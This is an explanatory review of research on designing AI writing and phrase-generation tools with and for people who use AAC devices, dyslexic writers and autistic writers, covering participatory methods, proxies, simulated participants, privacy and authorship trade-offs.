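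*I, Robot?* shows how letting software keep the record instead can misrepresent the writer. Tobias Weinberg, who has used AAC for over a decade, stored everything he typed in conversation for seven months. He trained an LLM on it and then used its suggestions for three months, keeping a diary throughout. He avoided swearing and certain jokes because he knew he was recording himself, and he then deleted expressions that he didn't want the model to produce on its own, so the record made him seem more polite than he is.

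Researchers call this kind of systematic study of one's own life autoethnography. Only Weinberg could have reported the jokes he didn't make. Hofmann, Kasnitz and colleagues used the method in *Living Disability Theory* (2020) and found ableism and oversimplified ideas of disability in accessibility research itself. But only people who do research can write an autoethnography. Weinberg reads easily and types on a full keyboard, and he and his colleagues limit their conclusions to literate AAC users without cognitive impairments. Joan would need to dictate her account to a researcher and have it read back to her, with the right to change it.

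Designers can use prototypes to learn what people value, even if they never intend to sell the product. In a study of heart implant security, researchers showed patients deliberately rough mock-ups of a wristband and a tattooed password, to suggest that the designs could still change. This approach helps most when people cannot describe what they want but would recognise it. Weinberg, Hong and colleagues asked AAC users guided questions about their culture, generated voices from the answers, and interviewed six of them about what they heard. *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025) takes prototypes to people with aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows a stroke or brain injury. Some cannot recall the word they need, so a program that waits for them to start typing it is little help.

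The charity could read three drafts aloud to Joan and ask which one she would send. It should avoid saying who wrote each draft, because she might well choose the one she thinks the researcher wrote. *User Interface Design for Low-literate and Novice Users* (Medhi Thies, 2014) cites a paper on this bias, "Yours is Better!", and also notes that technology can intimidate people who are new to it.

In co-design, participants make the prototypes. Daisy Yoo and colleagues had homeless young people, service providers and police officers build phones out of paper and clay. Each participant then picked one of the stories Woelfer had collected and decided whether the phone needed to change. *One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'*, whose lead author uses AAC, describes a three-hour workshop with four AAC users, which is a sensible pace for people who type to speak. In *Do-It-Yourself AAC*, Lee and Valencia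 (2026) asked people with aphasia to design AI communication tools for themselves. In a mixed group, faster speakers would settle the design before Leon finished his first sentence, so he should get the questions days ahead, and the group should discuss his ideas first.

### When somebody else answers

*What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021), a survey of 506 papers, defines a proxy as someone researchers ask about a disabled person's thoughts, preferences or behaviour instead of asking that person. Carers who talk about their own lives are not proxies. Peter's mother is the best source on how many weekends she loses to complaint letters, but she becomes a proxy when she says that Peter doesn't mind what the letters say. Only 14 of the papers (2.8%) focused on people with intellectual or developmental disabilities, compared with 220 on blind people and people with low vision,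 so researchers have little to check her answer against.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, argue for using proxies when people cannot give direct feedback. They cite studies in which carers reported accurately on someone's emotions, health and social life using standard questionnaires. These findings are a good reason to ask Peter's mother whether the damp is making him ill, but they give less reason to trust her on whether he would object to the phrase "vulnerable adult", because no quality-of-life questionnaire covers that.

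Carers and the disabled person may also want different things. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that relatives and carers of autistic people have often campaigned for medical treatment, while autistic people have preferred accommodation and less stigma.

People who are vulnerable themselves are not necessarily good proxies either. In *Elicitation and Empathy with AI-enhanced Adaptive Assistive Technologies (AATs)*, McDonald, Massey and Hamidi (2023) report that seven graduate students who used the team's privacy cards recognised the dangers to themselves, but assumed that collecting more data would simply give older disabled users a better tool. Unlike the older adults in the earlier study, the students did not assume that such a system would easily identify a user's condition.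 The researchers concluded that the cards produced "reflection but not empathy".

Friedman and colleagues want a member of the affected group to represent it, and an advocate to do so only when that is impossible. For Peter, the team should first try pictures, short questions and several visits. If his mother still has to answer for him, the team should record the answer as hers.

### Answers shaped by stigma or low expectations

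First-hand answers can mislead too. *I, Robot?* cites research in which AAC users worried that relying on AI-generated replies would make them look lazy or inauthentic. If Leon turns down a feature for that reason, the team learns what he expects other people to think, but little about the feature itself.

Low expectations have the opposite effect, since someone who has put up with a poor tool for years may call it fine. Weinberg grew up in Argentina and lost his speech at fifteen, when the only Spanish voices available were from Mexico and Spain. More than ten years later he heard an AI-generated voice that sounded Argentine, and he felt unexpected happiness and a pride in his roots that he hadn't known was missing. He could not have told someone a week earlier that he wanted this from a voice.

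Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences, because people have fitted them to what they think they can get. A researcher can test for them by asking what someone would want if their circumstances were different. Suppose Leon says he wants his complaints in formal English. The researcher could ask whether he would still want that if the landlord answered informal letters just as quickly. If he says no, he wants formal English as a way to get the heat fixed.

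The charity should still give him formal English, because the landlord hasn't changed. But it now has a reason to keep his own wording available and to press the landlord to accept it, since VSD treats rules and policies as part of what a team can redesign. It shouldn't overrule him on the grounds that stigma has distorted his judgement, because enough people already speak for him.

### Small samples and missing people

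Studies of these writers are small, which is understandable when each interview can take days. Martin and Nagalakshmi (2024), in *Aging Up AAC*, interviewed 12 autistic adults, Wu and colleagues interviewed 10 carers and professionals, and *I, Robot?* is about one man. Even one participant can show that a problem exists and why it matters, but a small sample can't show how common it is. If a tenth of all users strongly object to a feature, a random sample of six has about a 53% chance of including none of them.

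Value dams are awkward to use with small groups because a few strong objections are enough to drop an option. Researchers have set the threshold at around 7 to 10% of stakeholders. In a group of six, one person is 17%, so any participant can veto an option, but nobody outside the group can.

Those people are disproportionately likely to be both disabled and racially marginalised. In *Race, Disability, and Technology*, Desai, Lewis and colleagues describe searching the main digital library of computing research in 2020 for work on race and disability. They found very little, and most of it was irrelevant, including papers on blacklists and on "race conditions", a type of software fault. Papers that mentioned both usually gave only the percentage of participants in each category, not how race had affected their experience of disability.

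Surveying more people doesn't by itself reveal how their identities combine. Weinberg and colleagues surveyed 53 AAC users in eight countries but compared them on one characteristic at a time, such as American-born against foreign-born, and they warn that this may hide such combinations. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's Complicated* that standard metrics for AI-powered AAC are also poorly suited to capturing what people with several identities want from it.

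Recruitment is part of the problem. Desai and colleagues note that getting some diagnoses is a privilege of the white middle class, so a team that recruits by diagnosis will miss people who couldn't get one. A study of AAVE that collects speech recordings would exclude Leon because he doesn't speak, and a mailing list for AAC users would reach him only if somebody had told him about it. Desai and colleagues want researchers to consider race and disability together at every stage. The charity could start by recruiting through tenants' groups and churches as well as disability organisations.

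### Can a language model play the participant?

A team short of time and participants can now tell an LLM to answer as a disabled tenant, and several companies sell such simulated users. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested this approach with four models, including GPT-4, in the summer of 2023. They had the models answer nine open questions as people with 16 different American identities, and recruited 3,200 people for comparison. Some of these people answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then measured which of these two sets the models' answers resembled more.

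Asked what life is like in America for people with impaired vision, the models gave answers that were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to those people's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. Asked for a blind or partially sighted person's views on immigration, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because online text rarely identifies its author's disability, and text that mentions a disability is often written by someone who doesn't have it. The effect did not appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive.

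The models' answers also varied too little within each group. Training rewards a model for the most likely answer, so a hundred answers from a model varied less than a hundred from people on nearly every measure. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, turned GPT-4's answers into gibberish before they became as varied as people's. Asking the model to answer as someone with a name such as "Darnell Pierre", rather than as "a Black man", often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants, but they still differed. This method would not work for blind people or people who cannot read, because names don't indicate either.

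These models are now more than three years old, and current ones are far more capable. Wang and colleagues expected the problems to last as long as models learn mainly by predicting online text, but they made no claim about other kinds of training, which newer models receive much of. Their exact figures should not be applied to the models of 2026. Some later evidence still points to problems. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which teachers who had tutored simulated students reported that they were systematically inauthentic. Better training also cannot recover opinions that nobody wrote down, such as Joan's views on complaint letters, which she has never posted.

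Some researchers defend simulating participants, though they claim less for it than the companies do. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* also cites Anthis and colleagues, who consider simulation promising for pilot studies and generating hypotheses. *BlossomPsy* (2026), a paper on an AI personality test, used simulated participants to cover more personality types and stress-test the system, but kept humans as the main reference. Wang and colleagues accept some uses of this kind, for example when the material would distress real participants.

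They also found that random everyday personas, with details such as a cat named George, generally did at least as well as demographic labels at getting varied answers from a model. The charity could therefore simulate "a user who enters four words and never opens the draft" without asking a model to pretend to be a disabled Black man. That might well show that the tool invents details when it has too little to go on, but it would not show whether Leon wants his sister to read his letters.

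### What participants get out of it

If real people have to take part, designers should ask what those people gain. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part and uses their presence to justify what it already planned to do. They add that people already work for AI systems without pay or consent, for instance when they label photographs to prove they are not robots. If the complaint tool learned from every correction Leon makes, at two words a minute, he too would be working for an AI system without pay or consent.

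According to *Power to the People?* (2022), large American companies took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office products more cheaply. Customers gained something, but the method did not have to benefit the workers who took part and was very unlikely to give them any power. The paper also argues that people are participating only if they know that they are, so Leon's corrections do not count as consultation.

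The reply is that leaving people out would be worse, because designers would then rely on carers, students and language models, with the results described above. Sloane and colleagues don't recommend this either. They want organisations to treat participation as work, with consent, a way to opt out and an offer of pay. They want short consultations to be designed for their particular setting, and they want any project that claims to pursue justice to be a long-term partnership in which each side learns from the other. They doubt that a company can fully manage this, because it profits by selling one product in many places at little extra cost, while partnerships have to be maintained in each place.

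A local charity is better placed because it can pay Leon by the hour, ask before it keeps a letter, and go back to all three tenants to show them what it did and didn't change because of them. A company with users in forty countries could easily copy the payment and the consent form, but would find the return visits much harder.

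## What do people who communicate through a device want from generated phrases?

AAC users who have tried generated phrases generally want them to save time and effort and to sound like something they would say. These two wishes often conflict, because the quickest phrase is usually the one the user did the least to shape. The conflict is greatest for people who type as slowly as Leon.

### Why typing to speak is slow

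Leon's device shows an on-screen keyboard and tracks his eyes with a camera. He types by looking at each letter until the device enters it. Some people instead use switch scanning, in which the device highlights letters or groups of letters in turn and the user presses a switch when it reaches the right one. Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson (2025), in *‘What I Think about When I Type about Talking’*, put typical speeds at 8 to 10 words a minute for people who type with one finger or their eyes, and about 1.7 for switch scanning. At two words a minute, Leon needs more than five minutes to say "The heat goes off every night and the landlord won't answer."

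AAC devices have long offered word prediction and stored phrases to speed up communication, but these features often don't save time. Waller and colleagues explain that devices usually put predicted words in a row above the keyboard, so users have to look away from the letters to check for the right word, which often isn't there. They add that stored phrases are on a separate page, are available only if the user remembered to save them, and are hard to edit, so someone whose phrase nearly fits must either say something slightly wrong or start again. Annalu Waller, who has a speech disability, has often recommended both features to other people but uses neither herself. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) cites research showing that word predictions can make typing faster or slower, depending on how and when the device shows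 them.

Stored phrases work when the user can foresee the conversation, but users can't prepare answers to questions they don't expect. In *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine AAC users about how they handle meetings. The participants study the agenda, write their likely contributions in advance and rehearse them, sometimes misspelling a word so that the device pronounces it correctly. One has a button for asking whether there is any further discussion before a vote.

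### How a model turns a few letters into a sentence

An LLM can generate whole sentences from a few typed letters. Suppose Leon's sister asks why he is wearing a coat indoors, and he enters "h b o n". The program sends the model these letters, an instruction to treat each as the start of a word, and perhaps his sister's question, picked up by the device's microphone. The model then generates the sentences it rates as most probable, and Leon picks one. Without the question, the model could easily suggest "he'll be out now". Including the question should make sentences about heating more probable, but Leon's own "heat be off nights" may still not appear among the options, because few people write it that way.

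Other programs take a few keywords or draft a reply from the conversation alone. When the user types less, the model has to infer more of what they mean.

*Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) describes SpeakFaster, a program that expands heavily abbreviated text. In a simulation, it saved 57% more movements than a conventional predictive keyboard. Two people with ALS who type with their eyes wrote 29% to 60% faster with it. Nineteen people who don't use AAC also made fewer movements typing by hand on a phone, but their overall speed changed little.

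Some arithmetic shows why the slowest typists gain most. Suppose someone wants to say *n* words, types *k* of them at *r* words a minute, then spends *c* minutes reading the suggestions. If the chance that one of them is usable is *p*, and the user otherwise types the rest by hand, the suggestions save time on average when

*p* × (*n* − *k*) / *r* > *c*

Suppose Leon wants to write a twelve-word message and has typed two words. Typing the other ten would take him five minutes. If he reads print slowly and needs a minute for each list of suggestions, the lists save him time overall as long as more than one in five contains something usable. Someone who types 60 words a minute could type those ten words in ten seconds, so if she spends five seconds reading each list, more than half the lists have to contain something usable.

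In *Let's Look Before We Leap*, a handout from the AAC company AssistiveWare, Zisk and Niemeijer (2025) reach the same conclusion without a formula. They expect generated phrases to help mainly fully literate people for whom the physical effort saved on typing is worth the mental effort of checking. Someone who cannot read the list cannot check it, however much time they have. The formula also leaves out how much Leon minds saying something that is only nearly right. To find that out, someone has to ask AAC users what they value.

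### The fullest VSD study of AAC

In *A Stakeholder Value Framework for Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, Zolyomi, Koushik and colleagues (2025) asked about AAC in general, not generated phrases. They name VSD as their method, and they carried out an empirical and a conceptual investigation but did not build anything.

In November 2023 the researchers surveyed 13 AAC users and 14 conversation partners, who were parents, teachers and speech therapists. As far as they knew, none of the partners was connected to any of the 13 users. They then interviewed seven of the users in writing, six through online forms and one on the chat service Discord. They asked what made AAC easier or harder to use, how other people reacted to it and what individual needs the person had, then looked for values in the answers rather than asking about values directly.

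Two researchers identified the key values by coding, which means attaching labels to passages of text. They first searched one interview for anything that expressed a value and grouped what they found into a codebook. Each then coded the second interview alone. They compared results, merged some codes, added others and tried the codebook on one partner's survey answers. They coded everything else separately and settled their differences by discussion. Finally, they chose the key values based on how often each code appeared and how much it affected daily communication.

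| Theme | Value | Times coded |
|---|---|---|
| Ease | Ease of communication | 75 |
| Ease | Ease of adopting a device | 24 |
| Fulfilment | Full engagement with others | 66 |
| Fulfilment | Learning | 25 |
| Acceptance | Social acceptance | 49 |
| Acceptance | Self-acceptance | 12 |
| Adaptation | Flexible communication | 56 |
| Safety | Safety of self and others | 20 |
| Safety | Privacy | 2 |

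"Full engagement" means being fully understood and exchanging ideas and feelings freely. A teenager who took part said that most people "are not patient enough to talk with me", so more patient classmates would help him, as would getting phrases out faster. He loved talking to other young people who used devices, because he didn't have to worry that they would mistake his slowness for stupidity.

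The counts in the table show that a value came up without a direct question about it, which is good evidence that it matters to somebody. They can't support a ranking with privacy last, and Zolyomi and colleagues warn against treating their values as a hierarchy. Ease was bound to come up often because the researchers had asked what made AAC easier. They counted occurrences of a code rather than people, so someone who wrote long answers could add more to the counts than someone who wrote short ones. The counts also combine answers from AAC users, mothers and therapists, who may want different things.

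Privacy was mentioned only twice, but this is weak evidence that it matters little to participants. One wanted to lock his device with his face "because I always want my AAC device private". The interviews did not cover handing years of messages to an AI company, a topic that might have prompted more mentions. A team that uses value dams would also give two strong objections more weight than 75 mild remarks in favour.

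### Where autonomy and justice came from

Autonomy is missing from the table, which is surprising in a study of people whom others often speak for. Zolyomi and colleagues added it after reviewing 45 research papers on AAC published between 1990 and 2024. The papers did not name values explicitly, so the researchers inferred them from descriptions of people's goals, beliefs and needs. They also added performance, justice and two themes about the ambitions of designers and businesses. Half of the ten themes in the final framework therefore come from the literature rather than the participants.

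The participants may still have cared about autonomy. Two of them said AAC had made them more independent, which the researchers reported under acceptance but another pair of coders might have called autonomy. Still, citing the framework as proof that AAC users asked for autonomy would overstate the evidence, especially since in 12 of the papers the researchers had designed for AAC users but studied proxies.

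Justice covers research ethics and who pays for devices. Medicaid, a public health insurance programme in the United States, defines a speech-generating device as one dedicated to speech. People who depend on Medicaid funding may therefore be unable to get a phrase generator built for an ordinary tablet. An interview about daily conversation could easily miss this funding problem.

### Who is writing the answers?

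Zolyomi and colleagues could not see who was answering their written questions, or how. They recruited partly through Reddit and Facebook, paid for responses, and discarded four that were incomplete or contained random text. They recognise that participants may have used stored phrases or AI tools to write their answers, which would be a reasonable way for an AAC user to take part. But if someone typed "AAC good, feel better" and a model turned it into a paragraph about self-confidence and personal growth, the researchers would be coding values the model had added along with the participant's own.

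Some survey respondents may not use AAC. For *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, Weinberg and colleagues received 692 responses and kept 53. Their survey included trick questions, such as ones that let respondents claim to know invented AAC organisations. These and other checks removed 610 responses, many from people outside the AAC community and others written by AI. The team asked the remaining 82 people for proof, such as a photograph of their device. Of these, 29 didn't reply or sent obviously false evidence, including pictures of famous AAC users.

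Nothing suggests that this happened to Zolyomi's team, who also followed up with their interviewees by email. But researchers can't see somebody's device by email. Beneteau and colleagues held eight of their interviews by video and one in person, which let them record nods and gestures and see that an answer could take seven minutes. Weinberg's team accept that their strict checks may have excluded real AAC users who could not or would not prove that they used AAC. They also treated fluent answers without personal detail as suspicious, but an AAC user who had help from a model could give such answers.

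### First reactions to generated phrases

*The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of LLM-generated phrases with AAC users. Twelve people tried live suggestions for extending a short reply, answering questions about themselves and asking for help. They thought the phrases could save them time and physical and mental effort, but it was important to them that the phrases reflect their own style and preferences.

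Borgula (2023), in *Stephanie Valencia² Explores How Large Language Models Can Accommodate People with Disabilities*, adds that participants found some replies too formal for the occasion. They took pride in writing their own words, because that was how they showed their personalities. They saw that a model with their medical history would make appointments easier, but they worried about where the information would go.

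One of the prototype's examples shows how a generated phrase can change the user's meaning as well as their style. A partner asks how it's going, the user types "OK", and the program offers replies that include "I'm doing well, thanks". But someone who says only "OK" may be hinting that things are not going well. Models have improved greatly since 2023, and formality is probably the easiest of these faults to fix, but "OK" alone doesn't give any model enough information to work out how the user is doing.

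### Jokes

Jokes are hard to make through AAC because they don't work if they come late. Before Tobias Weinberg, an AAC user and researcher, trained a model on his own messages, he and his colleagues asked seven other AAC users whether timing or expressiveness mattered more when they were being funny (Weinberg, Kadoma et al., 2024, *Why So Serious?*). Three said timing and four expressiveness. One described noticing something funny while halfway through typing something else, and having no way to say it without losing the sentence.

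The team then built four interfaces that gave the user different amounts of control. Each transcribed the conversation through a microphone and used an LLM to suggest jokes.

- In the first, the user selected parts of the transcript for the model to joke about.
- In the second, the user steered with keywords or typed the start of the joke.
- In the third, the user chose keywords and then associations with them, and the program spoke the chosen joke at once, with no chance to edit it.
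- In the fourth, called Full-auto, the program simply showed the joke it rated best, which the user could speak, edit or replace.

Five AAC users tried them. They were willing to give up some control for speed when timing was critical, whereas earlier studies had found AAC users reluctant to leave such decisions to AI. Some of the five were still uncomfortable when the program blurred the line between their voice and its output.

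These findings fit together if people want different amounts of control on different occasions. Leon might let a program finish a joke he is telling his sister but insist on choosing every word of a complaint to his landlord. The study had five participants in a controlled setting, so it can't show how many AAC users would make the same trade, or whether they would still like it after a month. It also leaves out indirect stakeholders, the friends whose conversation the microphone picks up. Whether AAC users or the people around them want this kind of monitoring is an open question that Frisch and colleagues list.

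### A model trained on one person's messages

Training a model on the user's own messages is the obvious way to make it sound like them. For *I, Robot?*, Weinberg and colleagues started with 19,764 messages Weinberg had typed in face-to-face conversation. An automatic filter removed only 269 as potentially offensive, but he had been censoring himself all along. He once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour so there would be no record.

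He partly wanted the generated phrases to be politer than he was, because he did not trust a model to know when a dark joke would be welcome. A model can therefore show only part of someone's character because that person chose to decide for themselves when to express the rest. A designer who added the missing swear words would be overruling his choice.

The app offered a continuation in grey whenever Weinberg pressed the space bar. He could accept it up to any word, ignore it by typing on, or switch the feature off. In three months he accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%, most often taking a single word. He averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without. That gap is a poor estimate of the time saved, because his speed varied enormously between messages and he took suggestions when they happened to fit. The team call the improvement marginal. Leon might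 gain more, since he types much more slowly than Weinberg.

The suggestions were most useful when Weinberg was explaining his research. The model could also complete sentences that mixed Spanish and English. When he typed "Mi research es", it added "en human computer interaction". He rejected all 130 suggestions it made while he was rushing through an airport.

He rated his sense of control over his own voice at 3.94 out of 5 on average, but he was more ambivalent in his diary. He once accepted a sentence ending that was accurate but that he hadn't planned to say. This isn't necessarily a loss, since people who speak aloud also discover what they think halfway through a sentence. He was more troubled when he noticed the model pulling conversations towards his usual subjects and vocabulary.

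The privacy problems arose because the model had so much personal information about Weinberg. It completed a story about his family with correct details that he had mentioned only once or twice. It also brought up his religious background when he was introducing himself to academics. Encryption guards against theft and would not have kept the information from reaching the wrong listener. Privacy researchers use the term contextual integrity for the principle that information should be passed on only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. Weinberg usually shows people his screen as he types, so they could also read suggestions he hadn't accepted. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

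Zisk and Niemeijer describe this as a trade-off between authenticity and privacy, because a model that learns more about someone can sound more like them but can also reveal more about them. If Leon's complaint tool learned from his messages to his sister, it could include details about his health in a letter to the landlord.

### The voice that reads it out

Even a well-chosen phrase can sound wrong if the device reads it in the wrong voice. In *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, three-quarters of the 53 AAC users rated the importance of having a voice that reflects their cultural identity at 4 or 5 out of 5. Satisfaction with their current voices was lower among non-binary respondents (2.62 out of 5, against 3.56 for men and women) and among people born outside the United States (2.70 against 3.58), though these groups had only eight and ten members. In their comments, one person reported using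 a child's voice because it was the closest thing to a gender-neutral one, and an Australian wanted to swear "with the right twang".

Some people may prefer a voice other than the one they would have had without a disability, so it is safer for designers to ask. One respondent enjoyed voices that leave people unsure of their gender, and Zisk and Niemeijer note that some AAC users come to identify with a particular computer voice. In the survey, 57% rated the ease of personalising their voice negatively, so the controls need work whichever voice people prefer.

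A supplier can also take away a user's voice by changing it. Weinberg and colleagues report that when the company behind Weinberg's Argentine voice updated its model, the accent sometimes changed in the middle of a sentence. A company could similarly alter the model that generates a user's phrases. The right to keep an old version therefore matters more in a tool that speaks for its user than in a spellchecker.

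### Speed against authorship

In *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025) compare some uses of LLMs in AAC to facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which a helper holds a disabled person's hand over a keyboard, supposedly to help them type. Blinded tests showed that the words overwhelmingly came from the helper. Griffiths and colleagues had ChatGPT answer someone's remarks about the rain and a pub crawl, as a device might if it replied without waiting for its user. This produced a pleasant conversation with nothing in it from the user.

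The comparison is convincing for automatic replies and for a model that works from a profile somebody else wrote, such as a list of Peter's supposed opinions supplied by his mother. It does not fit Weinberg, who could read, understand and refuse each suggestion, and Griffiths and colleagues accept that a user's understanding makes an ethical difference. They worry most about children who are still learning language. A child may not have a finished thought for the device to express, and a fluent reply could replace the slow exchange in which the child and another person work out what the child means. Literate adults are in a different position, and Zisk and Niemeijer argue that they should make their own trade-offs.

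Some AAC users never get to refuse a suggestion, because somebody else sets up their device. *Helping or Homogenizing?* (Zastudil, Holyfield and colleagues, 2025) studied visual scene displays, in which a child touches part of a photograph to hear a word. Sixteen trainee speech therapists made displays with and without suggestions from a model. With suggestions, they were faster and more confident, but they accepted most of the model's suggestions with few changes, and their displays became more alike. A child given one of these displays couldn't know which words the therapist might otherwise have chosen.

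All of this would count as progress in words per minute, the usual measure of AAC. Frisch and colleagues propose also recording how often people correct a suggestion, when they settle for one that is close enough, and whether the conversation achieved what they wanted. Users would also review their own logs and rate how much control they kept. Researchers often test typing by asking people to copy set phrases, which makes errors easy to count. But people copying a phrase aren't trying to express anything of their own, so the test can't show whether the program misread their intention. Frisch and colleagues therefore recommend letting people write freely too, including names and other words that are hard to predict.

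They also suggest that a device could offer longer predictions as its user tires. This would save effort when the user most needs it, but tired people are worse at checking, so they may accept phrases they don't want, as with Ruth's autocomplete. It would be better to let users ask for longer predictions, and to leave anything they accept in that mode out of the training data.

GenieTalk, Waller and colleagues' prototype, eases the conflict by reusing the user's own sentences. Waller got the idea when she lost her voice for three days and found that she could point to things she had already written in her notebook. The program saves everything the user says with it and shows old sentences between the rows of the keyboard, close to where the user is looking. If it offers "I went home last night in a taxi", the user can select "night" to keep the first five words, then type a new ending. An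 old sentence can still appear in front of the wrong people. The evidence that the program works is mostly Waller's experience of using it on and off since 2019.

Designers can also give the user more time. AACrobat, an earlier prototype that Zolyomi and colleagues discuss, shows the listener whether the user is typing or about to speak, so a listener who sees that a sentence is coming has less reason to change the subject. It also lets the listener suggest words, which the user can accept or reject.

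Leon could use several of these designs on the same day. In a message to the landlord, the program could expand his four words, mark everything it added and wait for him to read it. With his sister, he could choose the first joke on the list and accept responsibility for it.

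## What do writers with dyslexia and autistic writers gain, and what do they give up?

Dyslexic writers gain help with spelling, structure and tone, but they have to check text they may find hard to read. Autistic writers gain help with working out what colleagues mean and avoiding accidental offence, but they may end up hiding their natural way of writing. Leon's main problem was speed, while the harder question for these writers is how many decisions to leave to the tool.

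### LaMPost

Older software for dyslexic writers mostly corrected or suggested single words. In *LaMPost*, Goodman and colleagues (2022) used an LLM to help with the larger problems of writing an email. The Google team interviewed seven dyslexic adults about their writing, then discussed ideas for AI tools with them as a group. The participants found it hard to organise their thoughts, keep things short, strike the right tone and proofread. They liked the idea of AI help but worried about privacy, control over the finished text and whether they could judge the program's advice. Goodman and colleagues don't present this work as VSD, but it served much the same purpose as a VSD empirical investigation.

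LaMPost looked like an ordinary email editor with an extra panel, which had three features.

- "Identify main ideas" summed up each paragraph in an outline, so that writers could check whether the email said what they meant. It could also turn the outline into a subject line.
- "Suggest possible changes" proposed instructions for a selected passage, such as making it less business-like.
- "Rewrite my selection" let writers type their own instruction, such as "to be more polite", and choose from several new versions.

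For each task, the program sent Google's model LaMDA a few worked examples followed by the writer's text, and the model continued the pattern. This technique, called few-shot prompting, requires no retraining, but its results depend heavily on the examples.

In early 2022, 19 dyslexic adults tried LaMPost in remote sessions of up to 75 minutes, each writing an email on a topic they had brought. Rewriting was the most popular feature. Nine people called it the most useful, mainly for shortening text and adjusting tone, although its average rating (5.26 out of 7) was only slightly higher than those for the outline (5.11) and the suggestions (5.05). Nine called the outline the least useful. Several who didn't like the outline still liked the automatic subject lines, including one man who always left the subject blank because nothing seemed to fit.

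The rewriting often went wrong, and 13 participants complained about inaccurate or unhelpful results. One rewrite mentioned "that nice patio" when the original email had no patio. Another participant asked for more detail and got less. The suggestions had similar faults, such as advice to use fewer commas in a sentence that had none. The team thought the worked examples might be part of the cause, because they came from emails by people of unknown writing ability and may not have resembled a dyslexic person's first draft. A data statement is meant to reveal this kind of mismatch, but the team knew of no public collection of writing by dyslexic adults to use instead.

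These mistakes are more dangerous for someone who has difficulty reading. One participant said that if the program offered to make a sentence more businesslike, he would accept whatever it gave him. Goodman and colleagues concluded that the LLMs of early 2022 were not ready for dyslexic writers' everyday needs.

The researchers also tested whether it matters that people know they are using AI. They told nine participants that the editor was "AI-powered" and made remarks such as "the AI is thinking". They told the other ten only that it was "enhanced". The two groups' ratings of usefulness, self-expression, autonomy and control did not differ significantly. But with groups this small, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about two points or more on the seven-point scale, and a few people in the second group talked about AI anyway. The test took place before ChatGPT's release,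 when dyslexic writers had less reason to fear that a reader would accuse them of using AI.

### The effort of staying in control

LaMPost showed up to 15 rewritten versions of a passage because the team wanted the writer to make the final choice. Twelve of the 19 participants objected to the number of options, and those who proposed a different number suggested three to five. Fifteen versions of a 40-word passage add up to 600 words, which is a lot to read for someone who finds reading and writing hard.

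Goodman and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between autonomy and cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. The same problem arose with the instructions. Six participants greatly valued writing their own, but others found them hard to phrase or worried about misspelling them, and six asked for ready-made ones such as "make it shorter". Even so, participants rated their sense of control over the email 5.58 out of 7 on average.

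Cutting the list to three options might reduce writers' autonomy very little, because a list too long to read does not help anyone decide. They would lose more if the tool hid their original text or replaced it without asking.

The second trade-off was between personalisation and privacy. Six participants wanted the program to learn from their earlier messages or choices, and one of them said this was the only way to avoid a "canned response". Seven worried about the program reading and storing their data. Tobias Weinberg's AAC model, which mentioned his religion in front of academics, shows that both groups had good reason for their views.

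In a later, shorter version of the paper, the team accept that their prototype may no longer reflect what LLMs can do. By late 2026 it is certainly out of date, and a current model is far better at lengthening a paragraph when asked. But a better model doesn't make 15 good paragraphs easier to compare, and it may make people less inclined to check its output. Goodman and colleagues had already warned that dyslexic writers who trusted a system might stop spending time and energy on assessing its results.

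### Newer tools for dyslexic writers

Most recent studies record how dyslexic people use commercial tools rather than measuring how well a current model works for them. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Experiences of Dyslexic Software Engineers* (2025), interviewees described using Grammarly for their writing and chatbots to get through long documents. One pastes in a paragraph and asks for the main points. This resembles LaMPost's outline, which was unpopular, although three of LaMPost's participants had already said it would be handy for reading other people's emails.

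*The use of generative AI by students with disabilities in higher education* (Zhao, Cox and Xuanning, 2025) surveyed 124 disabled students, with conditions including dyslexia, autism, ADHD (which affects attention and impulse control) and dyspraxia (which affects coordination). The students used chatbots and rewriting tools for many kinds of academic writing. Their main concerns were wrong answers, breaking academic integrity rules, and subscription fees. Fees would not have come up in a study of a free prototype, but a student who can't pay for the better version of a tool gets a worse service. The students also wanted a say in their universities' AI policies.

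Not all of these students rely on AI. *How is GenAI used by Dyslexic, Neurodivergent and Disabled students* (Fletcher, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that 31% of the students surveyed had never used it for their studies and 45% used it at least a few times a month. Another survey of British students found similar figures.

Some designers have tried to keep writers in control by having the model comment on a draft while the person does the rewriting. Hoff, Grünke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Effects of a ChatGPT-Assisted Writing Intervention on the Productive Writing Skills* with six German pupils aged 15 to 17 who had learning disabilities, a broader category than dyslexia. Each pupil wrote a draft, asked ChatGPT a ready-made question, such as whether the ideas were in a good order, and chose up to three of its suggestions to act on. One pupil had written that homework should be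 abolished because it was boring. ChatGPT suggested adding an example or consequence, such as what pupils could do with the extra time, and the pupil revised the sentence.

The pupils wrote more, and better, in the periods with ChatGPT than in those without it. Some of the improvement may have come from the lessons, because the ChatGPT periods also introduced structured planning and revision, while in the other periods the pupils did breathing exercises and then wrote without guidance. The format addresses two of the complaints about LaMPost, since nobody had to write an instruction or choose from 15 rewrites. It suits a classroom better than it suits an adult with a lot of email to answer.

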